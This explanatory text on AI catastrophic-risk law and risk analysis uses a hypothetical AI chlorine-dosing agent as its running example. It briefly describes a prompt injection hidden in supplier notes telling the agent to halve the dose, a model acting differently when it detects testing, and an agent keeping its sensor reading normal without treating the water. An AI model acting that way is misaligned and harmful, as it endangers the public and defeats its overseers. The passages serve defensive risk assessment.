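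Lawmakers could base coverage on what a model can do, which would match the danger more closely. Such a rule would cover a small model that could guide a novice through making a virus, and might exempt a huge one trained only to translate poetry. The EU AI Act partly takes this approach by letting the European Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its abilities and how many people and businesses use it. A developer whose model exceeds that threshold can also argue that the model should not qualify.

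Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, and later tests may understate them, particularly if the model detects that it is being tested. A computing threshold can serve as an early, imperfect trigger, with capability tests determining which further duties apply. SB 53 uses a version of this approach by requiring large developers to set their own capability thresholds.

None of these triggers would cover the power company's narrow controller. To cover it, a law has to include criteria based on how the system is used. The EU Act classes AI as "high-risk" if its makers intend it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This classification does not depend on computing power, so a small program can qualify.

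It is less clear what counts as a safety component. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property, which seems to cover a controller that can black out a city. But one of the recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the rules, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A pressure monitor that warns of a burst pipe fits that description. The power company could argue that its controller does not, because it runs the grid rather than just protecting it. Under that reading, some of the most dangerous systems would be exempt, but a court might well reject it because a recital cannot override the rules.

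The starting date for the high-risk duties has also been uncertain. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied its duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 and those for high-risk uses such as electricity supply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for these uses. An operator should therefore take the date from the current amended text.

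### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk and its computing and $500 million revenue thresholds almost word for word. The differences in coverage are small. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which excludes very few models because most leading ones are available there.

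New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. A university's frontier model could help a weapon-maker as much as a company's could, but few universities could afford to train one. The exemption would matter more if training became cheaper or if a company could move dangerous work into a university partnership.

Illinois's list of crimes appears to differ from California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, includes fraud among the causes. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, uses California's wording, "theft, including theft by false pretense". Theft by false pretense means obtaining property by lying, so this wording already covers many frauds. The single-incident rule would still be the main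 obstacle in the case of the million victims.

The governor of Illinois signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended law. Illinois also requires annual independent audits, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the requirements to undergo audits and publish a safety framework begin only in 2028. The audits are an important addition, but they check compliance with rules that have the same gaps as California's.

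### How the four cases come out

The table applies each text to the four cases. "Inside" means that the danger would meet the text's definition and the text would cover the system involved. NIST's scale has no coverage rule, so its column shows only how an assessor could rate the harm.

| Case | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | EU systemic risk | EU high-risk uses | NIST's severity scale |
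|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow grid controller, 80 deaths | Outside: not a frontier model, and no listed cause | Outside, for the same reasons | Outside: not a general-purpose model | Probably inside | Severe or catastrophic |
| Pathogen, 300 deaths | Inside if the help was expert-level and not public | Inside if the help was not public | Inside | Outside: no listed use | Severe or catastrophic |
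| One model at 40 utilities, 120 deaths | Outside: no listed cause, and perhaps no single incident | Outside, for the same reasons | Arguable | Probably inside, one system at a time | Severe or catastrophic at each utility |
| Frauds totalling $5 billion | Outside unless they are a single incident | Outside unless they are a single incident | Arguable | Outside: no listed use | Easy to miss, because each loss is small |

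The pathogen is the only case that all the frontier laws cover, and even then the developer might dispute how much its model contributed. The state laws and the federal bill deal with a model that someone misuses or that acts against its developer's wishes, but they do little about a model that fails at a job people depend on.

The EU's idea of systemic risk comes closest to covering the 40 utilities, since a defect that passes from one model into 40 controllers is a clear example of harm spreading through a chain of products. But the Act ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities". A developer could argue that misreading iced sensors is a weakness, not a capability, and that much simpler software could make the same mistake. One could reply that the defect reached all 40 utilities because they chose the model for its capabilities.

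The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models leaves this question open. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The frauds might count as manipulation. Infrastructure accidents are not among the four, although signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

Rules for infrastructure have the opposite weakness, because they place few duties on the developers of foundation models. The EU's high-risk duties fall mainly on the company that puts the controller on the market and on the utility that uses it. If that company built the controller on another developer's foundation model, that developer has to supply technical documentation but does not have to assess what would happen on the grid. In the United States, the mandatory reliability rules that followed the 2003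 blackout bind the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid, so they do not cover a company that only trains models.

Each of the 40 utilities could therefore follow its own rules and still miss the danger. Each would assess a controller that might kill three people, and its managers might reasonably decide that backup staff and protective relays were enough. They would not know that the other 39 utilities had the same defect. The developer might be able to find out, but the frontier laws do not require it to look, because they do not list malfunction as a cause.

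A drafter could close much of this gap by adding the failure of a frontier model in critical infrastructure to the list of causes. The developer would then have to consider what its model might do in a control room. To keep the duty workable, the drafter could limit it to cases where the developer knows, or could easily discover, that many operators in one sector depend on the model. The duty would be hard to apply to models that anyone can download, since their developers often cannot tell who is using them. The narrow controller would still need a rule based on its use, because no frontier developer is involved.

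The FRONTIER Act could make it harder for states to try this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit or incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. States could still regulate the companies that deploy and use AI. If the bill passed in this form, a state worried about the 40 utilities could require each one to disclose which model its controller runs on, but it could not require the model's developer to report on the danger the utilities share.

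## Finding the scenarios that could end in catastrophe

Each of the 40 utilities in the earlier example could assess its own controller carefully and still miss the danger they shared. Once a risk team has a definition of catastrophe, it has to work out how its own system could cause one. It first maps the system, lists its uses and misuses, and looks for features that would make a failure worse. It then traces the steps from an initial fault or hostile act to the final harm, and records which scenarios it dropped and why.

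A hypothetical water utility supplies 500,000 people from a river. An AI agent that runs on another company's foundation model controls the chlorine at its treatment plant. Every ten minutes, the agent reads the plant's sensors and the weather forecast, then sets the pumps that add chlorine. Too little chlorine leaves dangerous bacteria alive, and far too much makes the water poisonous. One operator watches from a control room and can override the agent.

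*Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) already describes a similar design, in which a language model proposes actions for a water treatment system, such as how much to drain and for how long. The model's instructions include alarm thresholds and prohibited actions. The design deals with water levels in tanks, a more limited task than controlling a city's chlorine.

### Mapping the plant and what depends on it

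The map starts with the equipment. Chlorine goes in near the river intake, the water sits in a tank for two hours while the chlorine disinfects it, and a sensor at the outlet measures how much chlorine is left. The agent, the low-chlorine alarm and the operator's screen all rely on that one sensor. A plan of the pipes would not show this, so the map also has to include where each reading goes.

The map should include organisations too. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, analysed Ontario's public water system, from the equipment up to management and government regulation. In 2000, contaminated water in the Ontario town of Walkerton had killed seven people and made about 2,300 ill. Heavy rain had washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well, and the utility was adding too little chlorine. A private laboratory found the bacteria and told the utility, but it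 had no legal duty to tell health officials and did not. A map of only pumps and sensors would not have shown this gap in reporting.

The last part of the map shows everything that needs the water, such as hospitals, dialysis clinics, food factories and the fire service, and everything the plant itself needs. The plant needs electricity, and also a working network connection if the agent runs in a distant data centre.

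No single company can draw all of this. The 2025 Berkeley profile for foundation models, by Barrett and colleagues, divides the work according to who has the information. The model's developer identifies risks in the model and tells its customers what they could not discover themselves. The company that builds a product on the model identifies risks in the setting where the product is used, asks the developer for the information it needs, and reports back any flaws it finds.

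### Listing uses and misuses

Under the 2022 guidance on catastrophic risk by Barrett and colleagues, teams also list plausible uses of the system beyond the intended one. At the water utility, managers might leave the agent unsupervised at night to save the cost of a shift. They might also copy it to a second plant that draws from a lake, where it has never operated. Each of these uses needs its own assessment, because a system that seems low-risk in its original job may not be low-risk in another.

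The 2022 guidance defines misuse to include accidents as well as malice. Its question for each case is whether someone could attack the AI system or use it to attack something else. Suppose the agent reads delivery notes from the chlorine supplier. Someone could attack the system by hiding an instruction in one of these notes telling the agent to halve the dose. An intruder with an engineer's password could instead use the system to attack others by asking the agent which valves supply the hospitals.

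Teams can find such cases by playing the attacker or by working through public catalogues of known attacks on AI, such as MITRE ATLAS. The guidance suggests involving staff from operations, security, policy and product development, among others. The 2025 profile adds social scientists and historians for scenarios in which AI interacts with wider society; a historian of public health, for example, would probably have brought up Walkerton.

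### Factors that raise severity

A general-purpose model can have hundreds of uses, and no team can study them all in depth. Barrett and colleagues therefore listed factors that could turn a failure into a catastrophe for society:

| Factor in the 2022 guidance | Example at the water utility |
|---|---|
| Linked failures across critical infrastructure or other essential services | Thirty utilities use the same agent, and it misjudges the same kind of storm at all of them |
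| Other harm that builds up across society | Slightly weak dosing makes a few people ill every week for years |
| Many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one | The underlying model can also help someone break into other plants |
| Goals that are a poor substitute for what people want | The agent's instructions are to minimise chemical costs while keeping the sensor reading within limits |

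Besides harm that adds up over time, the guidance warns of faults that appear only when a great many copies of a system make the same decision. Other faults stay hidden until conditions change, or do damage only in combination with another problem. For example, a weak chlorine dose may be harmless until sewage enters the river. A week's trial of one agent in dry weather would probably reveal none of these problems.

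The 2025 profile develops the list for foundation models, adding the ability to cause physical harm directly and to manipulate or deceive people. It also has separate entries for models that could improve their own capabilities and for agentic systems, which choose actions in pursuit of a goal. According to the profile, impact would typically be greater where more factors are present, particularly if they could interact in unpredictable ways.

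The dosing agent, for example, acts on its own, its actions have physical effects, 30 cities use it, and its instructions include a cost target that rewards saving chlorine. That target would push the dose towards the legal minimum in every city, so all 30 would enter the storm season with the smallest possible safety margin.

The profile does not yet score systems by these factors, although a scale has been considered. Without one, the list is more useful for telling a foundation model from a narrow system such as an invoice sorter than for ranking foundation models, since nearly all the leading ones have many uses and can run as agents.

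### From the first fault to the final harm

A factor is only a reason to investigate further. To find out whether a catastrophe could happen, the team has to describe how it would happen, step by step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this by naming a hazard (a possible source of harm), an event that releases it, and the consequence, then filling in the steps between them. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

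One pathway for the water utility might run as follows:

1. A storm washes sewage into the river.
2. The outlet sensor has drifted and shows more chlorine than the water contains.
3. The agent lowers the dose.
4. The alarm stays silent and the operator's screen looks normal, because both use the same sensor.
5. Contaminated water reaches homes and hospitals.
6. The laboratory needs a day to grow bacteria from its samples, so the warning comes after most people have drunk the water.
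7. Thousands fall ill within a few days, and the hospitals run out of beds.

Once the steps are written out, the team can check them. An engineer can say whether the sensor has ever drifted that far, and a doctor can say how many patients the hospitals could take. The team can also see where a safeguard could interrupt the pathway, such as a second sensor at step 2 or a warning to boil water at step 5. It can do all this before it estimates the probability of any step.

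Chin also describes risks along seven dimensions, mainly to match them with suitable safeguards. The dimensions are useful for searching as well, because changing one answer at a time can suggest a new scenario:

| Dimension | Question | Pathway above | A different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did anyone mean to cause harm? | No | A dismissed employee feeds the agent false readings |
| Competency | Did the model fail, or succeed at something harmful? | It failed | The agent finds a way to keep the reading normal without treating the water |
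| Entity | Did a person, an AI system or both cause it? | Mainly the AI system | The operator overrides a correct dose |
| Polarity | Was one agent involved, or several? | One | A purchasing agent delays a chlorine delivery to get a lower price |
| Linearity | Did events follow a simple chain, or feed back on each other? | A chain | A rumour makes residents fill their baths, so water spends less time in the treatment tank |
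| Reach | Did the harm fall on those involved, or on outsiders? | Outsiders | A chlorine leak injures plant staff |
| Order | Was the harm direct, or a reaction to an earlier effect? | Direct | People stop trusting tap water and drink from unsafe wells |

A team should not simply copy the six risks that Chin works through: weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. None is mainly about AI failing at an essential job, which is the concern here. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, Chin treats the harm from biological weapons as falling mostly on those directly involved, but a disease can spread to strangers. Chin also calls the dimensions subjective, and each pathway covers only one possible scenario.

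### Fault trees

Safety engineers have more systematic ways to build pathways. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards, asking at each level what would have to go wrong. Some branches need every cause below them, and others need only one. A small tree for the water plant might look like this:

- Under-treated water leaves the plant unnoticed. This needs both of the following:
  - Too little chlorine goes in, for any one of these reasons:
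    - the pump fails
    - the chlorine tank runs dry
    - the agent misinterprets correct data
    - the sensor reads too high
  - Nobody stops the water, which needs both of these:
    - the alarm stays silent, because it is faulty or the sensor reads too high
    - the operator does not notice, because of a distraction or because the sensor reads too high

The sensor appears in all three places, so one bad sensor is enough to cause the harm. A failed pump would cause it only if the alarm were also faulty and the operator distracted. Engineers call a combination of faults a minimal cut set if it causes the harm but would not do so with any one fault removed. This tree has four such sets, and the obvious place to start improving the plant is the sensor, which forms a set by itself.

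The method works well for equipment that wears out. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that it works much less well for software and people, because it assumes that accidents come from failures and that each part behaves the same way in the system as it does alone. In its account of the Mars Polar Lander, the sensors on the landing legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

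The water plant could have an accident of this kind even with an accurate sensor, a working pump and an agent that follows its instructions exactly. A sudden storm could wash dirt into the river, and the dirt would use up chlorine. The outlet reading would stay normal for two hours, because the water reaching the sensor would have entered the tank before the storm. The agent would raise the dose as soon as the reading dropped, but by then the tank would hold two hours' worth of under-treated water. An engineer could add a branch for a late response, but a search for broken parts gives little reason to think of one.

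A fault tree also covers only the harm at its top, so it cannot reveal a catastrophe that nobody has named. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, add that methods of this kind assume a clear triggering event. There might be no such event if a utility slowly came to depend on an agent that nobody could replace.

### Unsafe control actions

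System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses on commands rather than broken parts. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Next, it draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what information comes back. At the water utility, the health department regulates the managers, the managers set limits for the agent, the operator can override it, and the agent controls the pumps. The team then lists the ways each command could be unsafe and works out why each might happen.

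Sassofia's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (2024) gives four types of unsafe control action, following Leveson. Applied to the agent's command to raise the chlorine dose, they produce these cases:

| Type | Example | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| The command does not come when safety requires it | The agent leaves the dose unchanged as sewage enters the river | The sensor reads too high |
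| The command comes when it is unsafe | The agent raises the dose while little water is flowing, so the water becomes poisonous | Nobody told the agent that half the plant was closed for maintenance |
| The command comes too early or too late | The agent raises the dose after two hours of dirty water have entered the tank | The only sensor is at the outlet |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent returns to the normal dose when the rain stops, although dirty water is still coming downstream | The agent has a local weather forecast but no data from upstream |

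Three of these four examples involve no broken equipment, and the late response that was missing from the fault tree has its own row. The method also applies to people. Carlucci and colleagues used it on a hypothetical AI company whose agents write code. In one of their scenarios, the safety staff correctly decide to shut down an agent, but the company's approval procedure takes so long that the harm happens first. The water utility would have the same problem if its operator had to reach a manager by phone before overriding the agent.

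Some evidence suggests that STPA finds more scenarios than older methods. Leveson compared it with an expert fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and judged STPA more complete. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that traditional methods found and many others, at a lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a published plan for controlling an AI system and concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss.

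STPA does not estimate which scenarios are likely, so a longer list is not necessarily better. Its results also depend on where the team draws the system boundary. A perfect analysis of one water utility would not reveal that 29 others use the same agent. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards from the same sources. They used a language model to suggest some of their scenarios, and warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

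Gradual change is harder to see on a diagram of how a plant should work. After several false alarms, the utility might set the alarm to sound only at a lower chlorine level. It might then widen the range of doses the agent can choose, and later run fewer laboratory tests because they always come back clean. Each decision is reasonable, but together they remove most of the protection. To find this kind of drift, Carlucci and colleagues used a different method, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. In the Ontario study, Leveson added computer simulations of how the system would change over time.

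AI creates further gaps. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, a group separate from the Berkeley researchers) provides prompts to help analysts apply STPA to systems that contain AI. The prompts do not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves, or systems in which people and AI share control. The dosing agent and its operator arguably share control in this way.

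STPA and fault trees work best together. STPA is better for finding scenarios, and a fault tree is better for showing which combinations of faults would cause a harm the team has already identified.

### Recording what the team ruled out

Any thorough search produces scenarios that turn out to be impossible or minor. A team can drop them, but it should write down why, since a reviewer cannot otherwise tell a scenario the team rejected from one it never considered. Japanese guidance on STPA (向山, 2025) allows analysts to omit an unsafe action that is logically possible but clearly could not happen in reality, provided they note why. Carlucci and colleagues similarly reported two patterns they had discarded, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem.

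The water utility's record might include these entries:

| Scenario | Decision | Reason | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adds a lethal amount of chlorine at normal flow | Ruled out | The pumps are too small | The utility installs larger pumps |
| The agent reveals customers' addresses | Moved to the privacy review | Harmful, but not catastrophic | The agent gains access to data on hospitals or other sensitive sites |
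| All 30 utilities under-treat their water in one storm | Kept | Nobody can estimate the probability yet | The developer supplies data on shared failures |

The last column matters because a reason can stop being true. The 2022 guidance recommends deciding in advance which events should trigger a new assessment, such as a safeguard not working as expected. It also warns against ignoring a scenario because nobody can measure it yet, particularly if the harm could be severe. Unlike "too small a pump", "no data" is therefore not a good reason to rule out a scenario.

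### Signs of a poor search

A reviewer can often tell from the finished list alone that the search was poor. One sign is that every scenario on it has happened before, since the utility's old records cannot include anything its new agent might do. Past incidents are still useful, and the 2025 profile recommends databases of them for estimating likelihood, but the search must also go beyond them.

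A team can also miss a catastrophic scenario by studying each model by itself. Leveson and Thomas describe how rental cars once brought a ferry system in Washington state to a standstill. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, so the ferries' motion disabled the cars. Testing the device or the ferry alone would have found nothing wrong. Mylius found in 2025 that leading AI companies had published thresholds for dangerous abilities but had not described in detail any structured way of finding hazards. The EU's voluntary code of practice, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, now commits its signatories to search for systemic risks in a structured way and to develop scenarios for each one they identify.

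The operator's circumstances may also be missing. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, point out that lists of AI risks and standard tests usually ignore how people will use a model. A low rate of false statements may not matter in summaries of film reviews but could be serious in summaries of contracts. For the water utility, a developer's report that its model is 99% accurate on sensor data means little unless the utility knows what happens when the model is wrong. At one decision every ten minutes, a 1% error rate would mean more than one error a day.

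Finally, the list may describe only what the model can do today. The 2022 guidance suggests asking whether the answers would change over a period longer than the next year, and what would happen if much more powerful AI arrived early. The utility's agent could change overnight if the developer replaced the underlying model, while the alarms and dose limits would still be based on the old model's behaviour. The EU code requires developers to repeat the risk process before a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code does not bind the utility, which would have to repeat its own search for scenarios. It can do that in time only if its contract requires the supplier to announce a new version before that version starts controlling the pumps.

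## Estimating how likely and how large a catastrophe is

No AI agent is known to have made a city's tap water unsafe, so the water utility cannot estimate the danger by counting past cases. But it can break the scenario into steps, some of which do have past cases to count. Storms are common, sensors drift, and operators sometimes miss an alarm.

An event tree combines such steps. It starts with a first event, such as a bad command, and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both methods to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts divided a nuclear accident into smaller events, gave each one a probability and combined the results.

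### An event tree for the water utility

Suppose the agent sometimes sets a chlorine dose that is too low for the water coming in. Automatic limits should block the command, and if they miss it, the operator should notice. If both fail, under-treated water reaches homes. Even then, mass harm is unlikely, because the river may be fairly clean that day or a warning to boil water may come in time. The utility defines mass harm as at least 1,000 people seriously ill. All the numbers here are invented:

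| Step | Central estimate | Plausible range | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives a dangerous command | 4 times a year | 2 to 8 times a year | Logs; replays of past storms |
| The limits miss it | 1 in 20 | 1 in 40 to 1 in 10 | Tests in a simulator |
| Staff miss it too | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 | Unannounced drills |
| The water causes mass harm | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 to 1 in 5 | Past outbreaks; doctors' judgement |

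Multiplying the central estimates gives the yearly rate of mass harm:

4 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,500

The utility can check part of the tree against its logs. The tree implies that a dangerous command gets past the limits about once every five years, and past both the limits and the staff about once every 50 years. If two commands got past the limits in a single year, at least one of the first two estimates is probably too low.

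The figure of 1 in 2,500 also needs a range. Multiplying the four lowest values gives 1 in 300,000, and multiplying the four highest gives about 1 in 21, but all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much. Analysts usually deal with this by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. For the water utility, the middle 90% of results would run from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 160. (This assumes that each range in the table covers the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of ratios, and that the errors are independent.)

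The average of the results is about 1 in 650, almost four times the central estimate of 1 in 2,500, because the high results raise the average much more than the low ones reduce it. A utility that multiplies probability by consequence should use this average, since the central estimate would understate its expected loss.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the last step, the chance that under-treated water would cause mass harm. If the utility knew that chance exactly, the range would shrink to between 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 570. Knowing the exact rate of dangerous commands would hardly narrow it. To improve the estimate, the utility should study how quickly it could warn people and how many would fall ill. The last step is not necessarily the best place to reduce the risk, because halving any of the four inputs halves the result.

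Each probability must also account for the steps before it. The 1 in 10 for staff must be the chance that they miss a command that has already got past the limits. At this plant, the limits and the operator's screen rely on the same sensor, so a wrong reading that lets a command past the limits may well mislead the operator too. If staff miss 8 in 10 of these commands, the yearly rate of mass harm rises to about 1 in 300.

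Jackson and colleagues found that most current models of AI risk assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Checking it gets harder as a risk model gains inputs, because five inputs form 10 pairs that could be related and ten inputs form 45.

The tree for one plant cannot show how likely all 30 utilities are to fail in the same storm. Because the plants share an agent, that scenario needs its own tree that starts with the shared defect.

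### How much testing can prove

The utility might hope to skip these estimates and simply test the agent until it was sure. Suppose it wants to show that the agent gives a dangerous command less than once in a million decisions. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

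(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 333. Showing that it is below one in a million requires three million trials without a failure, which would take the agent 57 years at one decision every ten minutes. If the agent failed once during those trials, the utility would need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

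A simulator could run three million trials much faster, but the formula works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three million trials on ordinary days would reveal little about how the agent handles a storm, and replaying one storm thousands of times mostly tests the same conditions. The agent might also behave differently if it recognised the simulator as a test.

Aviation has the same problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a US rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this with test flights alone, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure.

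Tests are much better at finding common failures. If the agent gave a dangerous command once in every 1,000 decisions, 3,000 representative trials would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. Tests can also support individual steps of an event tree. About 60 trials without a miss would show that the limits miss fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous commands, and 30 drills without a miss would show that staff miss fewer than 1 in 10, provided the drills used commands that had already got past the limits. The last step cannot be tested this way, because the utility would have to send contaminated water to a city.

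### How large the loss could be

The tree treats mass harm as a single outcome, although 1,000 people falling ill is very different from 100,000. For many kinds of disaster, such as earthquakes and epidemics, most events are small and a few are enormous. Analysts often describe this pattern with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss that counts, and the exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A low α means a heavy tail, in which very large losses remain fairly likely. When α is above 1, the worst fraction q of events accounts for q^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss. If α is 1.1, the worst 1% of events accounts for 0.01^0.091, or about 66%, of the expected loss.

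The table compares three exponents, with a smallest loss of $1 million:

| Exponent | Median loss | Average loss | Chance that an event exceeds $1 billion | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | 1 in 2,000 | 66% |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 1 in 32,000 | 22% |
| 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million | 1 in 1 million | 10% |

The typical incident costs nearly the same in each row, but an event costing more than $1 billion is 500 times as likely in the first row as in the last. An analyst who has seen only typical incidents could not easily tell which row applies. Even in a record of 50 incidents, there is a 60% chance that none is among the worst 1%. At an exponent of 1.1, the worst 1% account for two-thirds of the expected loss, and the average of such a record would leave them out.

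When the exponent is 1 or below, the formula gives an infinite average loss. Real losses have a maximum, because a society can lose only what it has, but the average then depends heavily on the maximum the analyst chooses.

There have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate an exponent, and small AI incidents may follow a different pattern from large ones. A risk team should therefore not reduce the size of a disaster to one average. It can report the yearly chance of at least 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 serious illnesses separately, so readers can see how much of the risk comes from the worst cases.

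### Asking experts

When records and tests don't provide enough evidence, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way of turning experts' judgement into numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a common version of this method to estimate how much AI helps criminals attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

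Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. For each input, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), and afterwards each gave a second set of estimates separately. A full set was about 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a reason.

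This procedure is meant to reduce people's tendency to give ranges that are too narrow, stay close to the first number they hear, and overrate dangers that are easy to picture. It does not remove these biases. Experts who recognised the limits of their knowledge should have given wider ranges the further they were from the group's view, but the correlation between range width and distance from the group varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert apparently ignored the starting value supplied and gave an estimate three times lower.

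Experts can also be wrong as a group. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial that compared novices with and without AI:

| Median prediction of the share who would finish | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
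| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions. They may have forgotten how hard it is for beginners, although one trial with 17 virologists is weak evidence about virologists in general.

By contrast, experts have underestimated AI's own progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* found that most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Because experts also overestimated how much AI would help a novice in the lab, correcting all their forecasts in the same direction would not fix both errors.

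A more varied panel may help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends that panels on biological risk include weapons experts, who can judge whether an attack is realistic, and people who work on biodefence. Cybersecurity panels can compare their estimates with decades of incident records, but there have been few biological attacks, so estimates of biological risk depend much more on judgement.

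### Quantitative models of AI misuse

Several research groups have combined these methods to estimate the risk from AI misuse. The most detailed work covers cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues built nine models, ranging from simple phishing emails to espionage by leading state agencies. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The researchers first estimated these quantities without AI, then asked how they would change if attackers had AI that could complete particular tasks in two standard tests of hacking ability.

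Getting every number from the nine human experts would have taken months, so the team used them for only one of the nine models. For the other eight, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. The team then ran Monte Carlo simulations to estimate a range for the yearly damage.

With the AI available in October 2025, estimated damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could complete every task in the two tests. In some scenarios AI mainly added attackers, while in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. The simulated experts thought that the October 2025 AI could not help meaningfully with sophisticated break-ins during attacks on large infrastructure, but that the hypothetical AI probably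 could.

The two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce damage show that such results can depend on how uncertainty is expressed. The simulated experts' answers did include the possibility that AI might hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those used for attacks without AI. Cutting the high end of a range lowers its average, which accounts for part of the apparent reduction.

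In the ransomware model, human and simulated experts' estimates of probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences made some human estimates of the increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The comparisons are more useful, because they show where experts disagree and which step of an attack a defender might block.

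Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk of one person or a very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model has six inputs:

- how many people have a given level of education;
- what share of them could make the virus;
- what share the authorities would catch or stop;
- what share would try in a given year;
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic;
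- how many people would then die.

Righetti estimated the risk without help from advanced AI, and again for a hypothetical AI that had passed two thresholds. It would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and it would help produce satisfactory attack plans. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures. The brackets show 90% ranges:

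| Estimate | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

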